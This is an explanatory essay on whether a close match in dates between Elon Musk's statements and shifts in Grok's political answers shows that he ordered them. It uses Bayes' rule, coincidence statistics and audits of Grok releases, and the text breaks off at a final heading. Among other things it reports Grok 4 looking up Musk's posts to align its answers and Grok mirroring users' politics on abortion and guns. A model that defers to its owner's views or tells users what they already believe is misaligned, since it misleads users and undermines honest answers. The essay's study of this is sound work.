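# How much a close match in time between an owner's statement and a chatbot's change of slant proves about intent

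## From a match in dates to a claim about intent

A chatbot such as Grok, ChatGPT or Claude is built on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text how to produce more of it. The company that runs the chatbot can change it at any time. Some of the people who control these companies also comment publicly on politics and on their own chatbots. When an owner's comment and a change in the chatbot's answers fall close together in time, observers often infer that the owner ordered the change.

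On Friday 4 July 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice a difference (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On Sunday 6 July, at 7:01pm Eastern time, xAI added lines to Grok's published instructions. One was to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and another was not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025). *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published that week, said it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes or what he intended. He may have ordered Grok moved to the right, but a gap of two days does not settle either point.

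Slant is a consistent lean in a chatbot's answers toward a political side, a person or a company. An owner statement is a dated public remark by the person who controls the chatbot's company. The onset of a change is when the new behaviour began. A change is directed if it happened because the owner ordered or asked for it.

### What can change a chatbot's answers

The service runs on the model's weights, a file of billions of numbers set in training. A company can replace the whole file with a new model, as xAI did on 9 July 2025 when Grok 4 took over from Grok 3. Outsiders usually hear about a replacement on that scale because the company advertises it, but they can't tell from the version number how the political answers have changed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) had scripted users with randomly assigned politics question six chatbots, and compared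 two Grok releases. Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals.

A company can also train a model further without changing its name. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer that ranked high. The rankings depend on a rulebook and on the raters' own judgment. If a company rewrites the rulebook's page on abortion, outsiders see only the resulting answers.

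The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user's message, is by far the quickest way to change a chatbot's slant. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that a company can change the prompt instantly by editing text, but can't retrain a model instantly. So if answers shift two days after an owner's statement, the company probably didn't train a new model in response, though it may have had one ready.

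Whether outsiders can see a prompt edit depends on the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits Anthropic and xAI with publishing their system prompts and finds no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Even the published prompts are incomplete. Anthropic's leave out the descriptions of the model's tools, and its update log does not cover the version it sells to software developers. xAI's staff update their public repository by hand, a process that Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, calls clearly inadequate. He noticed that xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July on a line about not being afraid "to offend people who are politically correct", which appears nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published.

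Code assembles the final prompt, and the code can change too. Some of what it inserts varies by user. Willison relays a December 2024 finding that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, so two people who typed the same question gave the model different inputs. A published template shows the placeholders, but not what fills them or the code around them. The public knows the date of one change to that code only because xAI disclosed it. By xAI's account, in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July put old, deprecated instructions back into Grok's input for 16 hours.

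Search is another possible cause. Grok searches the web and X before it answers, so its answers can change when the material online changes, even if the company has done nothing. Outsiders can see these searches where the service displays them. Willison saw Grok 4 look up Musk's posts before it answered a question about Israel and Palestine.

Finally, a service may hold several models and route each question to one of them. If the company changes the routing rule, users get a different model under the same product name. Some services also run classifiers that block a request before it reaches the model, or filters that rewrite an answer before the user sees it. Users can rarely see any of this, so most of these methods allow a silent change, meaning one the company makes to the deployed service without telling users. Timoneda concludes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step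 produced a given behaviour.

### Five claims in one sentence

"He said it, then it changed" sounds like a single observation. It contains at least five claims:

- The chatbot's behaviour changed.
- It changed at about the time of the owner statement.
- The statement and the change lie closer together than chance would put them.
- The statement and the change have a causal connection.
- The owner meant the result.

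The first step is to establish that the chatbot's behaviour changed. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same question can draw two different answers in the same minute, and one screenshot from before and one from after may show only that randomness. Establishing a change takes repeated answers from both periods, preferably to many questions. The New York Times did something like this for Grok. Its reporters put 41 political questions to the model under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Such a comparison would show a difference even if the dates were unknown.

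The date of the chatbot's change needs its own evidence. Usually it can only be placed between the last recorded answer with the old slant and the first with the new one. The July edit is unusually well documented, yet sources still differ on when it was made and reversed. The Verge reports that xAI added the lines on Sunday evening, while the programmer whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed dated the edit to Monday. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on Tuesday 8 July, but the deletion that Neumann and colleagues reproduce from the public record is dated 9 July, which may only reflect a difference in time zones.

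Grok was already producing inflammatory replies between the Friday announcement and the Sunday edit, including one that repeated an antisemitic stereotype about Hollywood. Either something other than that edit caused those replies, or a change went live before xAI published it. The Verge allows for the possibility of unpublished changes. But an observer can't assume that the behaviour began when Musk spoke and then treat the match in dates as evidence.

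Timing bears directly on only one of the five claims, that the match is closer than chance would give. The shorter the gap between the statement and the change, the fewer pairs would fall that close together by accident. This reasoning holds only if the observer chose the statement, the change and the match window (the longest gap that counts as a match) before seeing which choices would make the dates fit.

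Even if the match in dates is not a coincidence, several explanations could account for it. Staff may have read the owner's remark and acted on it. The company may have scheduled the change weeks earlier, and the owner merely announced it. Or an outside event may have prompted the owner to speak and the company to act separately.

A causal connection does not prove that the owner intended the result, either. xAI's explanation for Grok 4's searches was that when a user asked what the model thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. If that is right, a post by Musk could change an answer the same day without anyone at xAI doing anything. xAI said the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, and that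 it was working on a fix to the model. Sometimes an owner also wants a shift and gets something else. Several of Grok's replies that weekend blamed cuts pushed by Musk for deaths in the Texas floods, which he is very unlikely to have intended.

Intent comes in degrees. The strongest is an order, where the owner tells staff how the answers should come out. A weaker one is a known preference, where staff do what they believe the owner would like without being asked. In February 2025 users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that an employee had pushed the edit through believing it would help, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted it once users pointed it out. By his account, the edit reflected a known preference at most, but he worked for xAI and so was not a neutral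 source.

Toleration is a still lower degree of intent, in which the owner learns of a change and lets it stand. The evidence for it is what happens afterwards. The record that Neumann and colleagues reproduce shows that three days after the deletion of 9 July, xAI added a similar line, which allowed politically incorrect responses if well substantiated. The company accepted this wording after a very bad week, which it blamed on other lines. This doesn't show whether Musk himself looked at it. The lowest degree is no intent at all, and Grok 4's searches belong there if xAI's explanation is true. A two-day gap is consistent with every one of these degrees, but a change is directed only if the owner ordered or requested it.

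### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how far a piece of evidence should move anyone. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

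A bicycle mechanic is repairing a flat tyre. In her experience, a faulty valve causes one flat in five and a puncture causes the other four, so the prior odds of a faulty valve are 1 to 4. The customer mentions that the tyre went down slowly overnight. If 90 per cent of faulty valves leak slowly and 30 per cent of punctures do, the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. The posterior odds are then 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The slow leak makes a faulty valve more likely than before, but a puncture is still the more likely cause. If the bicycle were of a make known for bad valves, and the prior odds were 4 to 1, the same slow leak would raise them to 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. If punctures leaked slowly as often as faulty valves do, the ratio would be 1 and the customer's remark would not change the odds.

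For a chatbot, the hypothesis is that the owner directed the change, and the evidence is a match of a given closeness. The top of the ratio is the probability of such a match if the owner did direct the change. This is less than 1, since owners can give orders in private and say nothing in public, or order retraining that takes weeks to show. The bottom is the probability of an equally close match if the owner did not direct the change. That match could come from coincidence, a scheduled update, eager employees acting without orders, or a common cause. Its probability depends on the base rates, which are how often chatbots change and how often owners speak, whether or not the two are connected. Readers can't estimate the bottom figure from a news story that reports only the match, so they can't tell how much weight to give "two days later".

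Both the content and the date of an owner's remark are evidence, so multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the timing evidence can count the content twice. An analyst who has already raised the prior odds because the owner "obviously wants this" cannot count that again when judging how suspicious the timing is.

### Four kinds of owner statement

The most informative remark is a promise to change a specific answer. On 10 July 2025, after Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk wrote "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." Latin Times' *Musk Rails Against Own Idiotic AI Chatbot* reproduces the post. The answer later became "low fertility rates", according to WBUR (2025). Such a promise identifies the question and sets a deadline before the change happens, so an observer has much less freedom to search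 for a match. It is also a declaration of intent, regardless of timing.

It still leaves some room for doubt. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Is Already Raging at Grok 4* noted that nobody could be sure which answer Musk would have preferred, since he had at various times named declining birthrates, Democratic state judges and empathy as the biggest threat. Any of the three would have seemed to match what he wanted. The deadline helps only if somebody asked Grok the question again the next morning. xAI had also released a new model the day before and was editing prompts that week, so the answer might have changed anyway.

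A complaint about an answer is weaker evidence of intent. It identifies the subject and what the owner dislikes but sets no date, so the observer has to decide whether a change three days or three weeks later counts as a match. Staff may also hear the complaint and act on it unasked, so even a match that is not a coincidence may reflect the owner's known preference rather than an order. A single remark can combine a complaint with a promise, as when Musk accused Grok in June 2025 of "parroting legacy media" in an answer about political violence and promised to fix it.

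When an owner has only stated a general opinion on the subject, close timing is very weak evidence of intent. In May 2025, Grok began inserting "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and taxes. Czopek notes that Musk and Trump were pushing the same unfounded claim at around that time. But an owner who often talks about a theme will have mentioned it shortly before almost any date, so a short gap is nearly as likely if he didn't order the change as if he did, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The opinion does show what he would like, so it belongs in the prior odds.

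Praise that comes after the change cannot have caused it. An owner who likes the new answers may praise them whether he ordered them or only noticed them, and because the change prompts the praise, the two will tend to fall close together in either case. The praise is therefore better evidence that he tolerated the change than that he ordered it.

Musk's announcement of 4 July is hard to place among these. Czopek quotes him describing an improvement already made, so the post would be praise after a change, and Sunday's edit would be a further event. The Verge also quotes Musk saying that an upgrade would come "in a few days". On that reading he was making a promise, but he didn't say which answers would change or in what direction, so almost any visible change in Grok that week would have kept it.

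## The case that close timing shows the owner's hand

People who believe Musk shapes Grok's answers usually argue that he keeps objecting to particular answers and promising to change them, and that the answers then change. They rarely rely on one pair of dates. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* called the July prompt edit "part of Musk's ongoing attempt to shape the bot's point of view". eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reported that the answers shifted with whatever was frustrating Musk on X that day. The Decoder described adjustments toward conservative talking points, "sometimes directly in response to Musk's own complaints".

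eWeek and The Decoder were both summarising an analysis that the New York Times published in September 2025. According to WBUR, its title was "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image". It is the best evidence this side has. The argument needs two things to be true: that edits to the system prompt moved Grok's answers, and that Musk was behind the edits. The Times tested the effect of the edits by experiment, but the evidence for Musk's part in them is mostly timing.

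### What the New York Times tested

The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They sent the questions to Grok through its API, the interface for software developers, along with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Because the questions stayed the same, comparing the answers under the 16 May prompt with those under a July prompt shows the effect of changing the prompt. WBUR reports that the study covered thousands of answers, so random variation between replies probably explains little of the result.

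According to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had by 11 July moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder reports only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which could be true even if its answers on them had not moved, but heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also reports that those answers moved.

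At least 21 of the 41 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, 21 or more would have moved right about one time in six. The count is weak evidence of a push in one direction, though it ignores how far each answer moved. The split by subject looks less like chance, but it isn't obviously the split Musk wanted, since his complaint that Grok is too "woke" covers social issues at least as much as economic ones.

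The Times read the leftward third as a sign of the limits Musk faces in altering Grok. That's plausible. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the newspaper "It's not that easy to control" and pointed out that Grok criticises Musk every day. But if every rightward move counts as Musk's success and every leftward move counts as a limit on his control, no result could count against the theory.

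Grok's answers didn't move steadily, either. heise reports that an update just after Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July shifted its answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. In one of the more striking examples, Grok answered on 8 July that there are "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two. If the 8 July answer came from the short-lived version, the change mostly reflects xAI's reversal of that update.

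The reporters also put the questions to a version of Grok that xAI offers to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant results from deliberate editorial choices. This seems right about the company, because somebody at xAI wrote the instructions and Grok is much more neutral without them, but it doesn't show who wanted them written.

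### The statements and the changes

On 17 June 2025, three days after a gunman killed a Minnesota legislator and her husband, a user on X asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Musk called this "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and added "Working on it". His complaint had no immediate effect. When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with him, it gave the same answer, citing 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths against 66 left-wing incidents with 19. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) gives the full exchange.

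When the Times asked Grok the question under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". The prompt came 19 days after Musk's statement, which was a complaint and an undated promise. The content matches well, because the question is the same and the answer moved to the side Musk favoured. A few hours after the Minnesota killings became national news, he had posted that "The far left is murderously violent".

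The "before" half of this comparison is weaker. Under the 16 May prompt, the replayed Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics", yet a month later the live Grok had told users that it was the right. The difference could have come from an unpublished edit, the posts that Grok found when it searched, or the way the user worded the question.

Several of Musk's statements could be matched to the 6 July edit. The closest in time is the announcement of Friday 4 July, two days earlier, but it can't match the edit in content because Musk did not specify what xAI had improved, as Amin (2025) noted at the time in *Did You Try 'Improved' Grok?*. The closest in wording is a post of 21 June, which Gold reported for CNN before the edit in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*. In that post, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true"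 to help train Grok. Fifteen days later, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. It also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, which recalls the "legacy media" complaint of 17 June.

Musk's statement closest in time to the chatbot's change contains nothing that the change could match, and his statements closest in wording came more than two weeks earlier. An observer who cites both "two days" and "the same phrase" is combining details from different posts, since no single post matches in both timing and wording.

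The shared phrase is still good evidence that whoever wrote the prompt had Musk's views in mind. But he posted it publicly, where every employee could read it, and he was asking for training data rather than dictating a prompt. The media line also had a predecessor in a prompt update two months earlier, which, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Lucas Hansen, the programmer who described the edit to Fortune, considered the July version more aggressive. So xAI was already moving this way before the June complaint, which may have sped up the change but can't have started it.

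The closest match in time is from 10 July, when Musk wrote that he would fix Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization "in the morning". eWeek reports that by the next morning Grok was answering with low fertility rates. The change came less than a day after his promise, but there is no wording to compare, only a theme he often raises.

A change to Grok's instructions is also a plausible mechanism. Latin Times reproduces Grok's original answer, which relied on the World Economic Forum's risk report and a similar list by the political scientist Ian Bremmer. On 11 July, according to The Decoder, xAI instructed Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". That instruction discourages reliance on the kind of source behind the answer Musk disliked, and xAI added it on the day he had named. Of all the sequences, this one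 best supports the claim that he was involved.

An instruction to distrust secondary sources doesn't explain why Grok settled on fertility, though. At the time, Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions on contested subjects, and The Decoder quotes a reasoning trace that reads "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". Grok could have found the fertility answer in Musk's own posts without anyone at xAI choosing it. eWeek reports that a July update told Grok to give extra weight to those posts, but The Decoder found no instruction in Grok 4's official prompt to consider Musk's opinions. eWeek's details need some caution, because it also says xAI blamed the July meltdown on a rogue employee, when the company blamed a code update. Within days xAI added a line, which Willison reproduces, requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". If Grok kept naming fertility after that,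 the search explanation would look much weaker.

### Four reasons to give these dates more weight than usual

Musk and his critics both spoke before the chatbot changed, which helps answer the usual objection to a match in dates, that somebody went looking for a suitable statement afterwards. In late June, before either July edit, Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said in Gold's article that Musk was "trying to make a model that reflects the things he believes". In July, the model's answers to some questions did reflect Musk's beliefs.

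An advance announcement adds more weight the more specific it is. "Will fix in the morning" could have been proved wrong within a day, while "Working on it" could hardly be proved wrong at all. A third promise falls between these two. In the week after the political violence complaint, when Grok had cited Media Matters and Rolling Stone, Musk told it "You are being updated this week", Futurism reports. The documented prompt edit came about a week after that deadline, so the promise fits the pattern only if the observer is lenient about timing.

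The second reason is Musk's power over xAI. If a senator had complained about Grok and the answer had changed the next day, few people would conclude that the senator ordered it. But Musk controls the company, and Czopek describes its programmers as working under his direction to remove "woke ideology" from Grok's replies. Gold cites an unnamed source who said that advisers had told Musk that Grok "can't just be molded" into his point of view. If the source is right, the idea of molding it had at least come up. However, Musk had the same power in the weeks when nothing changed, and on the day in February 2025 when, by xAI's account, an employee edited the prompt unasked. His power raises the prior odds that he ordered any given change, but it can't show which changes he ordered.

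The direction of the changes also fits Musk's statements, at least on political violence, gender and fertility. Timoneda found the same match in later releases, comparing Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July 2026. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the opening question. Grok 4.3 did so for 34 per cent of strongly liberal users, and it also answered conservatives more often. Timoneda adds that the data show that Grok's behaviour changed, "not why".

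A slant can match the owner's views for reasons other than the owner's intervention, as a test on Grokipedia suggests. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89 per cent of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia, while Democrats' biographies showed little difference on average. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the slant matched the owner's views.

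Koch and Posztos then ranked the politicians by their voting records in Congress. Articles leaned further right the more conservative the politician, and this slope was about twice as steep in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia therefore leaned further left on the most liberal politicians and further right on the most conservative. They suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They also checked whether Grokipedia favoured Musk's own candidates. Articles on the 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparable races without its money, a difference well within the margin of error.

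This is evidence against favouritism toward Musk's candidates, but not against an effort to make Grok less "woke", which he had publicly promised. An encyclopedia is also a different product from a chatbot. Still, it shows that a rightward shift can appear to match an owner's preferences but differ from them when measured more closely.

The last reason is repetition, which would strengthen the case most if it held. If, for illustration, the prior odds that Musk habitually orders changes are 1 to 4 and each match has a likelihood ratio of 3, a single match brings the odds to 3 to 4. Three independent matches have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which brings the odds to 27 to 4, or a probability of about 87 per cent.

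The matches aren't independent, however. The June complaint, the request of 21 June and the 4 July announcement are all matched with the same edit on 6 July. If we count changes instead of statements, there are only two matches, on 6 and 11 July, and the odds are 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent. Those two changes came only five days apart, and the same few employees, with the same idea of what Musk liked, could have made both, in which case the later match adds little. The calculation also leaves out any complaints that weren't followed by a change.

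xAI's decision to bring back a version of the "politically incorrect" line soon after deleting it is better evidence of a pattern. If the line had been one employee's whim, the company would have had every reason to leave it out. Its return suggests a settled preference at xAI, and Musk is the obvious person to have set it, whether by giving an order or by making his views well known.

### Praise for Grok 4.20

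In February 2026, as xAI began rolling out a test version of Grok 4.20, Musk posted that it was "BASED", slang for unapologetic about one's opinions. He called it the only AI that "doesn't equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land". According to Fox News, his screenshots showed Grok answering no, ChatGPT and Claude answering yes, and Gemini calling the matter complex.

Musk's screenshot about stolen land is much weaker evidence than his promise of 10 July, because he had already seen the answers and could pick the ones he liked. Anyone could have pointed out that the promise had failed if Grok had still been naming misinformation on 11 July. But if Grok 4.20 had answered yes about stolen land, Musk could have posted a different screenshot, or complained as he did in June.

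The screenshots also compare Grok with its rivals rather than with an earlier version of Grok, so they don't establish that the release changed anything. They may also partly reflect who was asking. In Timoneda's tests of Grok 4.3, a later release, Grok was the only chatbot whose answers on gun control mirrored the politics the user had shown when discussing abortion earlier in the conversation. If Grok 4.20 did something similar, Musk supporters' screenshots would tend to look more conservative than other users'.

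An xAI spokesperson gave Fox News a more useful statement, calling Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence, engineered to pursue maximum truth". This reads like advertising, but the company is claiming that it designed the result, and the claim would be evidence of that whatever its date. The statement doesn't mention any order from Musk.

### From the prompt to the person who asked for it

Replaying prompts is a sound way to learn what a prompt does. Kröger and Barkett tested a related method in *Don't Change My View* (2025). They asked a model the same questions repeatedly under two system prompts, converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the two batches were on average. Then they shuffled the answers between the batches many times. If shuffled batches are almost never as far apart as the real ones, randomness doesn't explain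 the difference. In 50 trials with Grok 4's real system prompt, the method flagged all 37 altered prompts and none of the 13 unaltered ones.

But Kröger and Barkett made the alterations themselves, so they already knew who was responsible. On a live service, their method would show only that the answers had changed. The Times could also tie a shift to a particular version of xAI's prompts, because it had their text. That still doesn't identify who asked for the version. The replay would have given the same result whether Musk had dictated the "politically incorrect" line or an employee had read his posts and written it to please him. The argument that Musk asked for it therefore has to rest on his statements, which fit both explanations in most of these sequences.

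A replay can also miss causes. One that used only the published prompts would have left out the line that xAI blamed for the 8 July posts. A replay can miss changes to the model's weights too. Dan Neely, chief executive of Vermillio, a company that protects celebrities from deepfakes, told CNN before the July edits that xAI could adjust Grok's weights and data labels in specific areas and topics. If it did, running old prompts on a single model would hide the effect, because the weights would be the same for every prompt. xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, midway through the period the Times studied. Outsiders can still read the old prompts in xAI's public repository, but as Timoneda notes, they can no longer query Grok 3.

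## The case that close timing proves little

A sceptic can accept that Musk wants Grok to agree with him, and that he has sometimes ordered changes to it, but deny that a close match in dates shows he ordered a particular one. Much of the reasoning comes from *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989), by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller. They define a coincidence as "a surprising concurrence of events, perceived as meaningfully related ...", a definition that a statistics course teaches in *Lecture 5*. They argue that four principles account for many coincidences: hidden causes, the psychology of memory and perception, the many outcomes that can count as a match, and the large number of opportunities for one.

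### Four sources of surprising matches

A hidden cause may connect the two events. For example, an owner who knows that a new version is nearly ready may talk about his chatbot more that week. The dates then match for a reason other than luck, so showing that luck was unlikely doesn't rule this explanation out. A secret order from Musk would also be a hidden cause, so the possibility of one doesn't by itself favour the sceptic. But an observer who has ruled out luck still has to choose between an order and everything else that could have linked the statement to the change.

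*Coincidences* (Singal, 2004) explains that coincidences seem more frequent than they are because people remember notable events and forget ordinary ones. Users will remember that Musk promised a fix one night and that Grok's answer was different the next day. They are less likely to remember a complaint that led to no change, or a week when Grok changed although Musk had said nothing relevant.

Someone has to judge which way a chatbot's answer leans, and judges can disagree. Timoneda's finding that Grok's answers on gun control mirrored the user's politics depends partly on which of two AI judges scored them, though both used the same written instructions. When Grok answered a bare "Yes" to whether people should have free access to guns, GPT-5.5 scored it 0, the most permissive score possible, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored it 5, the midpoint. Grok clearly mirrored the user according to GPT-5.5's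 scores alone, but chance would produce a pattern as strong as the one in Claude's scores about one time in five. A reader who has just seen Musk complain about an answer has no scoring instructions and a definite expectation, so the reader's own view could affect the result even more.

Diaconis and Mosteller's third principle is "multiplicity of endpoints", where an endpoint is any outcome the observer would accept as a match. Accepting near matches makes a coincidence more likely, as birthdays show. It takes 23 people to give an even chance that two share a birthday. If consecutive days also count, 14 people are enough, according to *Birthday Surprises* (2005), and among seven people there is about a 60 per cent chance that two have birthdays within a week of each other. Seven people form 21 pairs, and each pair has roughly a 4 per cent chance of falling that close together.

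An observer matching a chatbot's change of slant to its owner's statement has leeway in more than the date. The observer may count a change that came the next day or three weeks later, that repeats the owner's words or merely fits his politics, and that affects the answer he complained about or one on a related subject. Each of these allowances is reasonable, but together they make it much easier to find some match.

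Diaconis (1978) found multiple endpoints in experiments on extrasensory perception, meaning that several different outcomes could have counted as a success. He warned that such problems are hard to recognise from published records. They are also hard to recognise in a news story that quotes one post and one changed answer, because readers can't tell which other posts and answers the reporter would have accepted as a match.

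The last principle, which Diaconis and Mosteller called the law of truly large numbers, is that even a very unlikely event will probably occur somewhere if it has enough chances. Their example was a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months, which a newspaper called a 1 in 17 trillion long shot. As Stars and Stripes (1990) explained, that is the chance that a particular person who buys only two tickets, one for each of two New Jersey lotteries, will win both. But the newspapers would have run the same story about any double winner. Stephen Samuels and George McCabe, statisticians at Purdue University, calculated that the chance of a double winner somewhere in the United States was better than even within seven years and better than 1 in 30 within four months.

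By the same reasoning, the chance that one particular post by Musk falls within two days of one particular edit may be small, but observers would have been just as struck by a match involving another post or another edit. This is a good reason not to quote the small chance, but it doesn't show that the chance of any such match is large. Millions of people buy lottery tickets, while only a few control a major chatbot, so the chance of a match depends on how often those few speak and how often their chatbots change.

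### Timoneda's comparison of two Grok releases

Timoneda studied Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 and carefully documented a shift toward the owner's stated views, but declined to say that the owner intended it.

The study used scripts for five kinds of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each user says that the next election has got them thinking about abortion, and gives their view over several messages. The strongly conservative user wants abortion illegal with no exceptions, and the strongly liberal one wants it legal, "full stop". The user then asks "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran each script 50 times on Grok 3 in early February 2026 and 50 times on Grok 4.3 in July, for 750 answers from each release. He used GPT-5.5 to identify the answers that took a position and score them from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

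| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: mean score | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

The largest change was for strongly liberal users. Grok 3 agreed with them when it took a position, while Grok 4.3 gave them answers slightly on the restrictive side of the midpoint. Grok 4.3 also took positions with conservatives much more often than Grok 3 did. With strongly conservative users, it took a position 24 times in 150, compared with twice for Grok 3.

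Not all the scores moved to the right. Moderately conservative users got less restrictive answers from Grok 4.3 than from Grok 3, so an observer who tested only them could have reported a move to the left. The results also depended on how many times the user asked. Grok 3 took a position with only 4 per cent of strongly liberal users when they first asked, but with 56 per cent after they had pressed it twice. Someone who asked each release only once would probably have missed Grok 3's agreement with liberals, and so would not have noticed that it later disappeared.

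The change is also barely visible in the overall average. If a refusal counts as a neutral 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, because both releases refused most of the time. Among the answers that took a position, the average fell from about 5.7 to about 3.6, partly because Grok changed whom it answered and partly because it changed what it told them. Anyone matching a change to a statement therefore has to decide first what counts as a change, since these two reasonable measures give very different sizes for the shift.

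Timoneda's theory is that a developer with a stated political aim will produce a chatbot that leans that way, and the shift is in that direction. Even so, Timoneda says that outsiders cannot observe whether xAI intended the change or whether it was a side effect of other training decisions. This seems right, because the scores would look the same if the shift had been an accident.

The comparison between February and July is even weaker evidence. Timoneda preregistered the July study, putting its plan on record before data collection began, but the plan didn't cover the February conversations, which come from an archive. Without a plan, a researcher can choose which comparison to report after seeing the results. Using the same scripts in both months limits that freedom but doesn't remove it. The comparison also covers only Grok, so it can't show whether other chatbots' slant changed over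 the same months.

About five months separate the two tests, and Musk commented on Grok repeatedly in that time, so nobody can match the change to a single statement. The change may also have come before the first test. Timoneda tested the old model, Grok 3, in February 2026, but Grok 4 had replaced it as xAI's main model in July 2025, and the new behaviour could have arrived with any release from then until Grok 4.3. The change may therefore have happened seven months before Musk's post calling Grok 4.20 "BASED", which dates from the same month as the first test.

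### What an accusation has to show

Anyone who says that an owner manipulated a chatbot is accusing a particular person of a deliberate act. Sceptics argue that the accuser needs evidence that would be less likely under innocent explanations. Courts have sometimes convicted people based on a coincidence and later had to free them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds that the owner ordered the change are 1 to 4, and that an accuser ought to be 90 per cent sure, which means odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio must then be 36, meaning that a close match in dates must be 36 times as likely if the owner ordered the change as if he did not. Even if every ordered change came within two days of a matching remark, fewer than 3 per cent of other changes could do so. If the owner talks about his chatbot most days, far more of them will. For an accuser who has only to be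 more likely right than wrong, any ratio above 4 is enough, but a match in dates may not supply even that.

Musk's well-known views and his control of xAI make an order more likely, but they also make an employee more likely to try to please him without one. The same facts that raise the prior odds can therefore lower the likelihood ratio, so strong prior odds help less than they seem to.

A fair objection to putting the whole burden of proof on the accuser is that the company has the records. Musk can't prove that he never gave an order, but xAI could publish who wrote an edit, who approved it and what reason they gave. Outsiders can't get this information otherwise. Timoneda similarly argues that a developer's claim to be neutral is uninformative if nobody can check how the chatbot treats different users.

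The amount of evidence needed should therefore depend on the claim. A two-day gap is enough for a reporter to ask xAI for an explanation, but not to state that Musk gave an order. The company's explanation needs evidence too, because an accuser's failure to prove an order doesn't show that the change was a side effect or the work of one employee.

### An owner who promised the change

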